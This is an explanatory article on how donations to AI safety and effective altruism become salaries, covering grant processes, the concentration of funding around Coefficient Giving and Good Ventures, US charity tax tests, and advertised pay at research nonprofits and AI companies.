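# Donor-funded careers in AI safety and effective altruism: pay, concentrated funding and dependence

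## How a donation becomes a salary

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and to act on them. The two share many people, institutions and funders. Donations pay the salaries of much of the full-time staff in both, and most of that money comes from a few very rich donors, above all Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna.

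Critics of donor-funded careers object to different things. Some object to how much influence a single funder has. Others say that donors pay researchers to exaggerate the dangers of AI, or that wealth from AI companies will make researchers go easy on those companies. All of these critics assume that someone between the donor and the researcher can use the money to influence the researcher. Who could do that depends on how the payments work.

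### Who works in the field, and who pays them

About 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in September 2025, according to the latest count. About 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. Three years earlier, there were about 400 in total.

A little over half of the people in that count, about 600, worked for nonprofits funded mainly by donations. AI companies, from Google DeepMind down to small start-ups, employed about 180, university groups about the same number, and governments about 150. This split by employer type is rough because it relies on organisations' websites and, for the policy groups, on guesses about how much of each group's staff works on AI safety. It also leaves out Anthropic's policy team and academics who do AI safety research without calling it that. University groups also take grants from some of the same donors, so the number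 of people who depend on donations for at least part of their pay is probably higher than 600.

### The main funders

The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It grew out of GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007 to research charities for donors. Tuna and Moskovitz started their foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011, with money mainly from Facebook shares. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Stanford's centre on philanthropy (Stanford PACS), Tuna recalled finding almost no help for donors with large resources and no fixed idea of where to give. The couple partnered with GiveWell instead of hiring foundation staff.

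The joint project began in late 2011 as GiveWell Labs and became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014. It became independent of GiveWell in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). The two organisations now have separate staff and finances but still share board members. Tuna sits on GiveWell's board, and Hassenfeld, now GiveWell's chief executive, sits on Coefficient Giving's.

For most of its history, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to its own account, *The story behind our new name*. It now seeks out other donors, who supplied over $200 million in 2025. Shortly before the name change, Open Philanthropy's *Governance* still described Tuna and Moskovitz as funding most of its grantmaking and all of its operating costs.

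Of the other funders, Longview Philanthropy mostly advises rich donors, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, makes both grants and for-profit investments. Schmidt Sciences, funded by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, supports academic research. The Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants, many of them to individuals. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, planned to join these funders in 2026.

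### From shares to payslip

A donor who sold shares and gave away the cash would owe tax on the gain, but giving the shares to a foundation avoids most of that tax. Good Ventures Foundation's *Form 990-PF*, the yearly return that a US private foundation must file, reports that the foundation received $1.9 billion in gifts in the year to June 2023. It also sold $2.0 billion of publicly traded securities that had a cost basis of $235 million. The foundation owed 1.39 per cent tax on its net investment income, which came to little more than one cent per dollar of securities sold.

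The money may then go unspent for years. According to the filings on ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* page, Good Ventures had assets of $7.9 billion in June 2024 and took in more that year than it paid out. Nobody can take this money back for private use, but no particular charity or field has a claim on it. A donor-advised fund, which is an account inside a public charity, has the same effect without a foundation. The donor makes an irrevocable, tax-deductible gift to the account and requests grants from it later, as B Charitable, one such charity, explains.

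Good Ventures has no employees, and its return lists Tuna and Moskovitz as working one unpaid hour a week each. The choice of grantee therefore begins with a grantmaker, one of perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world who investigate and recommend AI safety grants. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, an investigator usually identifies a possible grantee, has a first conversation and writes a short case for senior colleagues. If they agree, a fuller investigation follows, which typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Complex or multi-year grants usually take four to six months. The investigator then sends a longer write-up to a manager and the senior leadership, who often decide within two weeks. Some senior staff can also recommend grants from small discretionary pools without the standard approval.

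The donors have had a say in these decisions too. Open Philanthropy described a rule in March 2017 that at least half of each programme officer's grantmaking had to go to grants whose case Karnofsky and Tuna both understood and supported. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, the donors also hold two of the four board seats at Coefficient Giving LLC, which employs the grantmakers, and Tuna chairs the board.

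That company generally recommends grants to a body that holds the money and pays them, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, or one of Coefficient Giving's own charitable arms. The paying body checks the recipient's legal standing and gives formal approval. Coefficient Giving reports that more than 99.5 per cent of the grants that passed the internal decision have gone through, and in most of the exceptions the grantee had asked to cancel or postpone. In 2024 the median wait for payment was 22 days for a US nonprofit and 76 days for a university abroad.

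According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, most awards have an end date by which the grantee must have spent the money or committed it by contract. Indirect expenses may not exceed 10 per cent of direct costs at a university, and the usual limit elsewhere is 15 per cent. Under the 15 per cent limit, an independent charity can spend up to 13 cents of each grant dollar on overheads.

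The money then reaches the payroll of the charity, which is the researcher's legal employer. The charity withholds income tax, pays the employer's share of payroll taxes and provides the insurance, pension and leave that its contracts and local law require. The job may be permanent even though the grant that funds it is temporary. Coefficient Giving's fund for farm animal welfare, another cause with deep roots in EA, normally makes two-year grants, according to *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience*. Renewal requires a new application and investigation. If the fund decides against renewing, it often pays for one more year at the same level to ease the transition, but it does not guarantee this.

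### Routes without an ordinary employer

A new project often has no charity of its own to receive a grant, so it may use a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives money and runs payroll for such projects. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical safety research, spent most of 2022 as a project of Players Philanthropy Fund and incorporated as a separate charity that October, according to FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency*. The sponsor is usually the legal employer of a project's staff, with ordinary tax withholding and whatever benefits it offers. Their jobs still depend on the project's funding, because the sponsor pays them from the grants it holds for the project and can stop when these run out. Sponsorship also gives outsiders less information about a project's finances. FAR.AI's finances for those months are included in the sponsor's tax return instead of being reported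 in a separate one.

A researcher can instead take a grant personally, with no employer, and so takes on an employer's duties. These grants can be very short. Longterm Wiki lists a $12,000 grant that the Long-Term Future Fund made in January 2023 as a four-month salary for independent research and for building up the field in South Africa. In *Things for grant applicants to remember about living expenses*, Wise (2022) pointed out that a self-employed person pays both the employer's and the employee's contributions, sometimes every quarter, and in the United States may also have to buy health insurance. She suggested short-term disability insurance to replace paid sick and parental leave, but warned that most policies cover a pregnancy only if they began before it.

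The payment can be taxable even if the funder calls it a grant. NOPI's *Tax Treatment of Stipends, Awards, Fellowships, and Honoraria* explains that under US rules the tax treatment depends on why the funder paid and what the recipient must do in return. If a private foundation gives an individual money for travel, study or similar purposes, the law treats the grant as a taxable expenditure unless the tax authority has approved the foundation's procedures in advance, as the IRS's *Private Letter Ruling 202210025* (2022) restates. Foundations can still make such grants, and Good Ventures reported some in the year to June 2023, but the approval requirement gives them a reason to pay individuals through a public charity.

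Individuals may also have to wait longer than charities. After a pause in grantmaking, the Long-Term Future Fund and its sister, the EA Infrastructure Fund, gave priority to registered charities and told everyone else to allow extra time, according to EA Funds' *Evaluation Process Update*. A charity with reserves can cope with such a delay more easily than a person who has to pay rent.

Fellowships bring in many of the newcomers. MATS, a research training programme in Berkeley and London, asks for 40 hours a week over 12 weeks in its winter 2027 round. Fellows get a weekly stipend, housing, travel, office space and weekday meals. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* describes the stipend as a private grant for independent research and a seminar, rather than a wage, and says fellows may owe tax on it under their own country's rules. In earlier rounds the legal payer was a different nonprofit,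 AI Safety Support, according to an older version of the same page. About 80 per cent of fellows who apply for a six- or twelve-month extension receive one. After that they need a job or another grant, as do many others. Programmes of this type expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026, about twice the whole workforce of the previous autumn.

Regranting, in which a donor gives to a person or fund that then chooses the final recipients, adds a step to any of these routes. Manifund, a platform that opened in 2023, picks individuals for their knowledge of a field and lets them recommend grants. The recipient then signs an agreement that limits the money to charitable purposes, according to Manifold for Charity's *Process for selecting grantees*. The whole process can take only days. A charity that signs hires and insures people in the normal way, while an individual who signs is self-employed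 for as long as the project's budget lasts. MATS stipends often reach fellows in a similarly indirect way. Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 in 2019 to the student project from which MATS grew, and the programme has depended on donors' grants since.

### Restricted money, runway and legal form

Two charities with the same income can offer very different job security, depending on whether their grants are restricted. An unrestricted grant, also called general support, can pay for anything within the charity's mission. A restricted grant pays for a stated project, and at Coefficient Giving the grantee must return any money left at the end or ask for an extension. If a grant is restricted to technical research, the charity's director cannot use it to pay the policy team.

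This affects runway, the length of time an organisation or person can keep going on the money in hand. A charity that spends $250,000 a month and has $3 million in the bank has a year of runway if it can spend the money on anything. If half of the money is restricted to a project that accounts for a tenth of the spending, the charity can pay the rest of its staff for less than seven months. When a grant is up for renewal, the farm animal welfare fund aims to open an investigation at least three months before the grant closes, but a decision on a full application can take up to three months, and payment comes after that. A charity that depends on one such grant may not know whether it can pay next quarter's wages until the current grant is nearly gone.

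An employer's legal form determines which money it can use. US research charities normally fall under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which makes gifts to them deductible but allows them only a little lobbying. A 501(c)(4) organisation may lobby freely, but its donors get no deduction. Coefficient Giving has a 501(c)(3) arm, Coefficient Giving Advisors, and a 501(c)(4) arm, the Coefficient Giving Action Fund. People whose job is to lobby for new laws therefore rely on donations that cost donors more. They also have less money available to them, because accounts like B Charitable's can make grants only to public charities.

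To qualify as a public charity rather than a private foundation, a 501(c)(3) may also have to show that its support is broad enough. Coefficient Giving tells its grantees that grants from the Good Ventures Foundation do not count as public support, but grants from its donor-advised funds do. A charity can therefore pass the test even if most of its income originally came from one couple.

### Three ways dependence could matter

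Even staff who do good work can lose their jobs if donors change their minds or the donors' shares collapse in value. A permanent contract protects them only until the organisation's money runs out. When many employers rely on the same donor, a researcher who loses one job may find that the others have stopped hiring too.

Funders can shape the field's priorities. Besides accepting or rejecting proposals, grantmakers ask for budgets that enlarge one line of work and shrink another, tie later payments to milestones, and look for founders to start organisations they think the field lacks. Coefficient Giving typically identifies most of its grantees itself and only occasionally opens a general call for proposals. A question that interests no large funder can go unstudied even if nobody has rejected a proposal to study it.

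Funding can also skew conclusions in two ways. In a selection effect, funders choose people who already hold certain views, so funded work favors those views even though nobody changes their mind. In an incentive effect, people change what they study, say or conclude because their income depends on it. Suppose a foundation worried about AI supports ten researchers and nine of them publish warnings. If all nine held that view before they met the foundation, selection explains the result, and each would have written much the same on another salary. If only four did, incentives may have influenced the other five, but so may evidence they found in their work. The published papers would look identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing what the researchers thought before the grant or what they do after it ends.

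Coefficient Giving acknowledges in its conflict-of-interest policy that its grant investigators are often closely tied to the community of funders and grantees in their area. People tend to find grantees among those they know and agree with. Because grants come up for renewal, grantees have a recurring reason to care what the investigator thinks. Readers of the resulting research cannot always tell who funded it, because Coefficient Giving lets grantees choose whether to name it as a funder in their papers.

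## How much of the money comes from a few donors

About 72 per cent of the money that the main AI safety funders gave in 2025 went through Coefficient Giving. It expects to more than double its giving in 2026, but its share will probably fall to a little over half because the other funders' combined giving is growing faster. The amounts below come from the 1 November 2026 edition of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants. Each percentage is the funder's share of the column total.

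| Funder | 2025, $ million | Share | Expected 2026, $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72.2% | 1,000 | 54.0% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13.5% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 10.6% | 200 | 10.8% |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 5.3% | 100 | 5.4% |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | 100 | 5.4% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6.2% | 64 | 3.5% |
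| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2.4% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 2.6% | 40 | 2.2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 1.8% | 20 | 1.1% |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 0% | 11 | 0.6% |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | – | 10 | 0.5% |
| Manifund | 6 | 1.1% | 8 | 0.4% |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 0.2% | 4 | 0.2% |
| Total | 566 | 100% | 1,852 | 100% |

Several of these funders are new. Lightcone Commons, which opened in July 2026, runs shared grant rounds for several donors. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors, mostly for work in Europe and Asia. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, began making grants at scale in 2026. The German technology investor Jan Beckers launched the GTR fund in September 2026 with €50 million to spend over three to seven years. The Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August.

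### Measuring the concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared shares, in percentage points. A market with a single firm scores 10,000, and a market of many small firms scores close to zero. For 2025 the calculation is:

72.2² + 10.6² + 6.2² + 5.3² + 2.6² + 1.8² + 1.1² + 0.2² ≈ 5,400

Coefficient Giving's share accounts for about 5,200 of those points. The index for 2026 is about 3,300, of which Coefficient Giving accounts for 2,900. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same index, which is fewer than two for 2025 and about three for 2026.

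US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800. The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* gives the example of five equal firms, which score 2,000. The FTC, which also applies the guidelines, has confirmed that they remain in effect. The authorities chose the threshold to identify mergers that might harm competition, and they don't enforce it against philanthropists. It is still a useful benchmark, because a charity that has lost its main funder is in much the same position as a customer who has to find another supplier.

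The index overstates how much choice applicants have. According to Manifund, the OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety work, Astralis does not take unsolicited requests, and Macroscopic does not respond to most proposals. Longview and Schmidt Sciences had no suitable call open in November 2026. The funders that did offer some way to apply expect to give about $1,142 million in 2026, and Coefficient Giving accounts for 88 per cent of that. Applicants can compete for less than this total because Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees itself.

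### Weaknesses of the estimates

Many of the amounts are guesses. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is extrapolated from more than $130 million in grants that it was finalising in June 2026, and by November it had not published a list of them. The $40 million for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund comes from private communications, while Trace, a grants database that Manifund also runs, lists $25 million for the same fund. Trace covered more than 800 funders by November, but Manifund warns that some of its totals are best guesses for funders that do not report.

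The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* put Longview's 2026 figure at about $350 million by doubling the growth in its running total over the first half of the year, from $89 million to $266 million. The November edition uses $200 million, a target from Longview's hiring materials. On the July figures, Coefficient Giving's expected share was 56 per cent and the index was about 3,800. The fall since then comes mostly from adding Astralis and from larger estimates for smaller funders.

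Some money is counted twice. For example, Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot a three-year grant of $25.6 million in 2025, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. The Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. These overlaps have little effect on the overall shares, since leaving out BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund would raise Coefficient Giving's 2026 share by less than one percentage point.

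Unpublished grants are a larger problem. The $409 million for 2025 is the sum of two public lists, $324 million from Coefficient Giving's fund for AI and $85 million from its fund for opportunities in global catastrophic risk. Coefficient Giving often adds grants to these lists long after making them. A comment on Jacco's *Historical EA funding data* (2025) suggested that the lists might at that point be missing as much as half of that year's spending on catastrophic risks, and Jacco revised the post's totals in response. But the second list may include grants that have little to do with AI. Coefficient Giving's share of 2025 funding would be 76 per cent if it actually gave $500 million, and 67 per cent if only the AI fund is counted.

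The table also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety research. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, estimated this at $32 million a year for four companies. It multiplied the size of each safety team by its typical salary, then doubled the result to cover computing, offices and other costs. This came to about $600,000 per person at OpenAI and Anthropic. Applying that figure to the roughly 180 safety staff whom companies employed in September 2025 gives $108 million. Including this sum would lower Coefficient Giving's share for 2025 from 72 to 61 per cent. The true figure is probably higher, since pay and computing budgets at these companies have grown, but none of this money is available to charities seeking grants.

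### Coefficient Giving's own totals

Coefficient Giving's published totals differ from the $409 million in the table because they cover different work. In September 2026, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reported commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building up institutions). Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. That description does not mention AI policy, which may explain much of the gap between $351 million and $409 million. Biosecurity, counted separately, received another $65 million in 2025.

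Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team alone gave $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants, according to the organization's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The letter also reports that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all causes, from malaria to housing policy. The $1 billion expected for 2026 is for AI alone.

These are commitments, and grantees may take years to spend them. The 2026 total includes more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, exceeds the expected 2026 giving of every funder in the table except the OpenAI Foundation and Longview. In a year of very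 large commitments, a funder's share of the money committed can therefore be higher than its share of the salaries that charities pay that year.

The totals can also change quickly. In a March 2026 letter, Coefficient Giving's CEO warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year because some teams would spend their time creating new organisations. But in August alone it committed $352 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, slightly more than in all of 2025. When one organisation supplies most of a field's money, a change in its plans changes the field's budget by a similar proportion.

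### Donors, advisers and single budgets

The table shows who chooses the grants, but they don't always supply the money. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied roughly a fifth of the money that Coefficient Giving directed in 2025. Coefficient Giving has not published the split for AI safety. If the proportion was the same there, Good Ventures supplied about $327 million, or 58 per cent, of the AI safety money in the table for 2025.

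Moskovitz also gives through other channels. In 2026 he became the second donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had relied on Tallinn, and he is paying for $29 million of the $63 million that its main round recommended. He has also contributed to Lightcone Commons, with about $5 million planned for its first round. If every dollar that Coefficient Giving directs to AI safety in 2026 came from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna would supply 56 per cent of the expected total. If a fifth came from other donors, the couple's share would be 45 per cent. Pledges by Anthropic's founders and staff could reduce it further in later years.

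Concentration among advisers also matters, because two donors who rely on the same grantmakers may both turn down the same proposal, while one donor who gives through several independent funds offers an applicant several chances. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used twelve part-time recommenders in 2026. It also gives about 40 other people budgets of $400,000 to $500,000 each for faster grants. At Coefficient Giving, 43 staff work on AI-focused grantmaking teams, according to Manifund, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator. That gives individual grantmakers more freedom, but they still work within one organisation's strategy.

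Separate funders can also share advisers. JueYan Zhang, who runs the Tactical Opportunities Fund, sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme with Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI strategy at Coefficient Giving until 2025. The head of the Transformative AI Fund is one of the fifteen evaluators for Lightcone Commons. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving handed BlueDot its programme for people changing careers, along with a grant to support it. Applicants now deal with BlueDot, but some of the money still comes from Coefficient Giving.

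An individual charity can depend on one donor more than the field as a whole does. In late 2024 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated that Good Ventures provided more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety, and that the organisations it could fund often got 80 per cent of their money from it. He called this an extreme degree of centralisation. Todd had just helped to recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so he knew many of the applicants, but he gave no calculation for either number. He also guessed that only about a quarter of the money was available to groups doing types of work that Good Ventures had stopped funding or did not fully fund, which would put Good Ventures' share nearer three-quarters than half.

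The two estimates are compatible, because a donor who avoids some charities supplies a larger share of the other charities' money than of the field's total. Suppose a donor supplies 72 per cent of a field's money and gives nothing to charities that receive 10 per cent of the total. The donor then supplies 72 of every 90 dollars that the other charities receive, or 80 per cent.

Few charities publish enough to show how much of their budget comes from a few donors. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the research group's main supporters in 2025. The list does not show how much each funder gave, and FAR.AI could have several funders and still be unable to survive the loss of one. A partial figure is available for BlueDot, which had raised $71 million in total by September 2026.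 A single $25.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving made up 36 per cent of that.

### Other causes in effective altruism

Giving across effective altruism is also concentrated, though less so than in AI safety. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem* (Moore and Hoeijmakers, 2025) puts the total at about $1.2 billion in 2024. Coefficient Giving accounted for more than $600 million, GiveWell for at least $200 million and Founders Pledge for $140 million. Those three shares alone give an index of at least 2,900. However, GiveWell and Founders Pledge both raise money from many donors, so there are more independent sources of money than there are organisations.

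*Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026) estimated that about 86,000 people gave through these organisations in 2025, up from 69,000 a year earlier, and that a small share of them provided most of the money. A charity with thousands of small donors can usually plan for some to leave each year, but it is harder to plan for the loss of one donor who covers half the payroll.

Farm animal welfare is the closest comparison to AI safety. The movement has a global budget of less than $300 million a year, according to *The $120 Million Question*, a post from Senterra Funders. Senterra is a network of donors that together provide 75 per cent of the philanthropy for reforming or replacing factory farming. Its members include Coefficient Giving and the Navigation Fund, another large foundation. Coefficient Giving alone provided a similar share of AI safety funding in 2025, but Senterra's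 share comes from many donors who mostly give their own money. They coordinate, so their decisions are not fully independent, but a charity that loses one of them may still keep the others.

The money can also go mostly to a few recipients. Farmers Weekly's *Silicon Valley cash shapes UK animal welfare agenda* reported that Coefficient Giving has made farm animal grants to more than 170 organisations, and that the ten largest recipients have received over half of the total. People who work in that field therefore depend on few employers as well as few funders.

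### The US public support test

US tax law has its own measure of dependence on a few donors. To count as publicly supported, a charity must usually show that at least a third of its support over five years came from the public, according to the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*. Gifts from any one individual, company or private foundation count as public support only up to 2 per cent of the charity's total support. The rest of a large gift still counts in the total, so it lowers the public share.

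Suppose a charity receives $10 million over five years and $8 million of it comes from one private foundation. Two per cent of $10 million is $200,000, so only that much of the foundation's money counts as public. If the remaining $2 million comes entirely from small donors, all of it counts. The public share is then:

($200,000 + $2,000,000) ÷ $10,000,000 = 22 per cent

This is the highest share the charity could have if all its other donors are private. If the $2 million came from two individuals who gave $1 million each, the limit would apply to them too, and public support would be three times $200,000, or 6 per cent.

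A charity with 22 per cent public support fails the one-third test but may still qualify. The IRS allows a charity with more than 10 per cent public support to show from "all the facts and circumstances" that it normally receives a substantial part of its support from the public or from government. Under the one-third test, a single private foundation can supply at most about 69 per cent of a charity's support, because its money counts as public support only up to 2 per cent of the total and other donors must supply at least 31.3 per cent. Under the 10 per cent rule, the limit is about 92 per cent. A grantee that got 80 per cent of its budget directly from the Good Ventures Foundation, the proportion Todd described, would therefore have to qualify under the 10 per cent rule.

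The IRS's *Publicly supported charities* describes a separate test for charities that earn much of their income from their work. To pass, a charity must receive more than a third of its support from gifts, membership fees and charges for its services, and no more than a third from investments.

New charities have time to find other donors because the calculation first matters in their sixth year. After that, a charity that passes in one year keeps its status through the next, so it loses that status only if it fails two years in a row. It then becomes a private foundation, and the rules for private foundations are often stricter and more expensive to follow. The Tax Adviser's *Public support for not-for-profits* points out that donors may also find that status unattractive.

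The 2 per cent limit does not apply to government grants, including those from foreign governments, according to IRS training material. Money from other public charities is also exempt, according to *Calculating Public Support & Large "Excess" Contributions*, a guide by the charity Well-Fed World. Grants from Coefficient Giving's donor-advised funds therefore count as public support. If the $8 million in the example came from one of those funds instead of a private foundation, the public share could rise from 22 to 100 per cent.

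## What the jobs pay, and the dispute over what they should pay

Full-time pay in AI safety and effective altruism ranges from about £40,000 a year at AIM, a London charity that trains people to start charities, to several hundred thousand dollars for researchers in California. Some charities that hire technical researchers have raised their offers sharply since 2024 and now advertise salaries close to those at AI companies, though without company shares. Charities elsewhere in effective altruism often pay much less, and people in the movement disagree about whether they should.

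### Stipends and grants to individuals

Newcomers often start on a stipend. MATS will pay fellows $6,400 a month in its winter 2027 round, up from $5,000 in autumn 2026. That comes to about $17,700 over the 12 weeks, and fellows also receive housing and other benefits. Those who get an extension receive $7,680 a month, or about $92,000 a year. MATS also gives fellows a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month, which pays for experiments and is not income.

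Grants to individuals can be much smaller. The Long-Term Future Fund's four-month grant in January 2023 for work in South Africa came to $3,000 a month. AIM's training programme used to pay participants a flat £1,900 a month. Participants now choose their own amount, usually between $2,000 and $5,000, and those with greater needs can ask for more.

### What tax returns show

US charities must report the pay of their leaders and best-paid staff on their public tax return, Form 990. Ryan Kidd of MATS collected these figures from many AI safety and EA organisations for 2019 to 2023, while MATS was reviewing its own salaries. The most common pay figure in 2023 was about $178,000.

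That figure describes senior staff better than it describes the whole workforce. Apart from officers, directors, trustees and "key employees", a charity has to list only its best-paid staff, and only if they earn more than $100,000, so many junior researchers and assistants appear on no return. Kidd thought this made little difference to the yearly medians, because the reported salaries seem to follow a lognormal curve, which has a single peak and a long tail of high values. If the curve is already low at $100,000, few people should earn less than that. But the curve describes only the people charities had to report, so it cannot show how many others there are, and the true most common salary is probably lower than the reported one.

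Some of the highest salaries are missing too. Kidd included the staff of Open Philanthropy's nonprofit arm, but the organization's best-paid people probably worked for its limited liability company, which does not file a Form 990.

Staff once reported much lower pay. An early edition of the EA Survey, a poll of people in the movement, found a median salary of $38,559 at EA organisations and a mean of $50,000. Those figures are not comparable with Kidd's, because the survey also reached junior staff and may have missed some organisations.

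Kidd also found that charities of similar size, such as Redwood Research and FAR.AI, paid very different amounts for equivalent jobs. He suspected differences in funding were the main reason. According to ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, the nine paid people on Redwood's 2022 return received between $212,000 and $385,000. In 2024 its chief scientist received $315,000 and its chief executive $272,000.

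METR, a charity in Berkeley that tests what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are, listed eleven paid people for 2024. Including pay from related organisations, they received between $145,000 and $268,000, with a median of $236,000, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. Some may have worked for only part of the year. The two people who served as chief executive that year received $243,000 and $248,000, and two of their colleagues received more than either of them.

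The Center for AI Safety, which does research and promotes safety standards, paid its executive director $321,000, its policy lead $213,000 and a research engineer $192,000, according to Lucidodata's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, which covers the center's 2024 filing. Pay was lower at the EleutherAI Institute, a nonprofit that studies how AI models work. Lucidodata's *The EleutherAI Institute* lists $165,000 for the lead researcher and $104,000 for another researcher in the same filing year.

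### Pay advertised in 2026

Advertised salaries are now well above those in the tax returns. In March, METR (2026) advertised a salary range for technical staff that starts at about $286,000, more than any of the eleven people on its 2024 return received. It is willing to pay exceptional researchers much more than the top of the range. An earlier METR advertisement offered research engineers a starting salary of $180,000. 80,000 Hours' *Redwood Research* page lists a minimum salary for researchers that is $35,000 more than Redwood's chief scientist earned in 2024.

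Not all other charities have kept pace. The salary range for a *Research Scientist/Research Engineer* at Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems, starts at $250,000, which is the most that FAR.AI normally offers a *Senior Research Engineer*.

Grantmakers' pay depends mainly on seniority. Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* lists starting pay at four levels for a hiring round that closed in May 2026. The effective altruism *Opportunities Board* later advertised for US policy grantmakers at Coefficient Giving in Washington. The OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* lists a pay range close to what Coefficient Giving offers its programme officers.

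Safety researchers at AI companies receive more than a salary. OpenAI's job ad *Researcher, Alignment* offers equity and, for some staff, bonuses. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) also offers equity on top of the salary range. A repost of Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team*, for a team that looks for dangerous abilities in AI models, gives the same salary range as Redwood's research jobs.

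| Job | Employer | Advertised pay, $ thousand a year |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Redwood Research | 350–850 |
| Technical staff | METR | 286–503 |
| Researcher | Transluce | 250–500 |
| Senior research engineer | FAR.AI | 150–250 |
| IT systems administrator | Redwood Research | 250–300 |
| People operations lead | Redwood Research | 200–250 |
| Senior programme officer | Coefficient Giving | 257–320 |
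| Programme officer | Coefficient Giving | 225–280 |
| Associate programme officer | Coefficient Giving | 205–254 |
| Senior programme associate | Coefficient Giving | 152–189 |
| US policy grantmaker | Coefficient Giving | 165–256 |
| Programme officer, AI safety | OpenAI Foundation | 220–300 |
| Alignment researcher | OpenAI | 295–500, plus equity |
| Alignment researcher | Anthropic | 350–500, plus equity |
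| Frontier red team researcher | Anthropic | 350–850, plus equity |

Only some of the ranges include retirement contributions. Coefficient Giving's figures for US staff include a contribution of 15 per cent of pay, up to $24,500, so a senior programme associate on $151,800 gets about $129,000 as salary and $22,800 in a retirement account. METR matches employees' retirement savings up to 8 per cent of salary, on top of the base, according to its *Careers* page. An advertised range shows what an employer is willing to pay, but most new staff may start near the bottom of it.

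METR describes its base salaries as competitive with top AI labs, and the table supports this, but METR cannot offer equity. Levels.fyi's *Anthropic Salaries* (2026) lists total pay at Anthropic, including shares, from about $199,000 for trust and safety work to $759,000 for software engineers. These figures come from employees who chose to report their pay, and they do not show safety researchers separately. The value of the shares also depends on when someone joined.

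The gap in salary alone is wider for directors. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was offering about $550,000 for a head of preparedness, who would lead its work on severe AI risks. That is roughly twice what the heads of Redwood and METR received in 2024.

### Comparison with ordinary charities

Pay in AI safety is high by the standards of other charities. In a 2013 talk, the fundraiser Dan Pallotta said that chief executives earned an average of $232,000 at US medical charities with budgets above $5 million, and $84,000 at hunger charities. Prices have since risen by roughly 40 per cent, so the hunger charity figure would be nearly $120,000 today. Coefficient Giving's lowest starting pay for a grantmaker is about $30,000 higher.

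The difference can also be large for office jobs. In the comments on the EA Forum post *Jobs at EA-organizations are overpaid, here is why*, the poster pointed to an EA office in New York offering an office manager $85,000 to $100,000. Typical pay for that job title in the city was about $55,000. A commenter replied that an office manager at Google earned $85,000 and that setting up a new office with little local help was harder than the usual job.

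Both sides had the numbers right, but one compared the salary with what other employers pay for the same job, and the other with what the person hired could earn elsewhere. Many EA organisations fill operations jobs with people who could have worked in consulting or software, so a salary can be generous for the job and still a pay cut for the person. Redwood's salary of $250,000 to $300,000 for an IT administrator with as little as one year's experience is open to the same argument today.

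### The case for restraint

A charity pays its staff from the same budget as everything else. Salaries and related costs make up more than half of spending at AIM, which starts charities that work on problems such as poverty and factory farming. AIM's leaders broadly accept the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that it is hard to justify taking much more than you need when the money could do far more for people who have much less.

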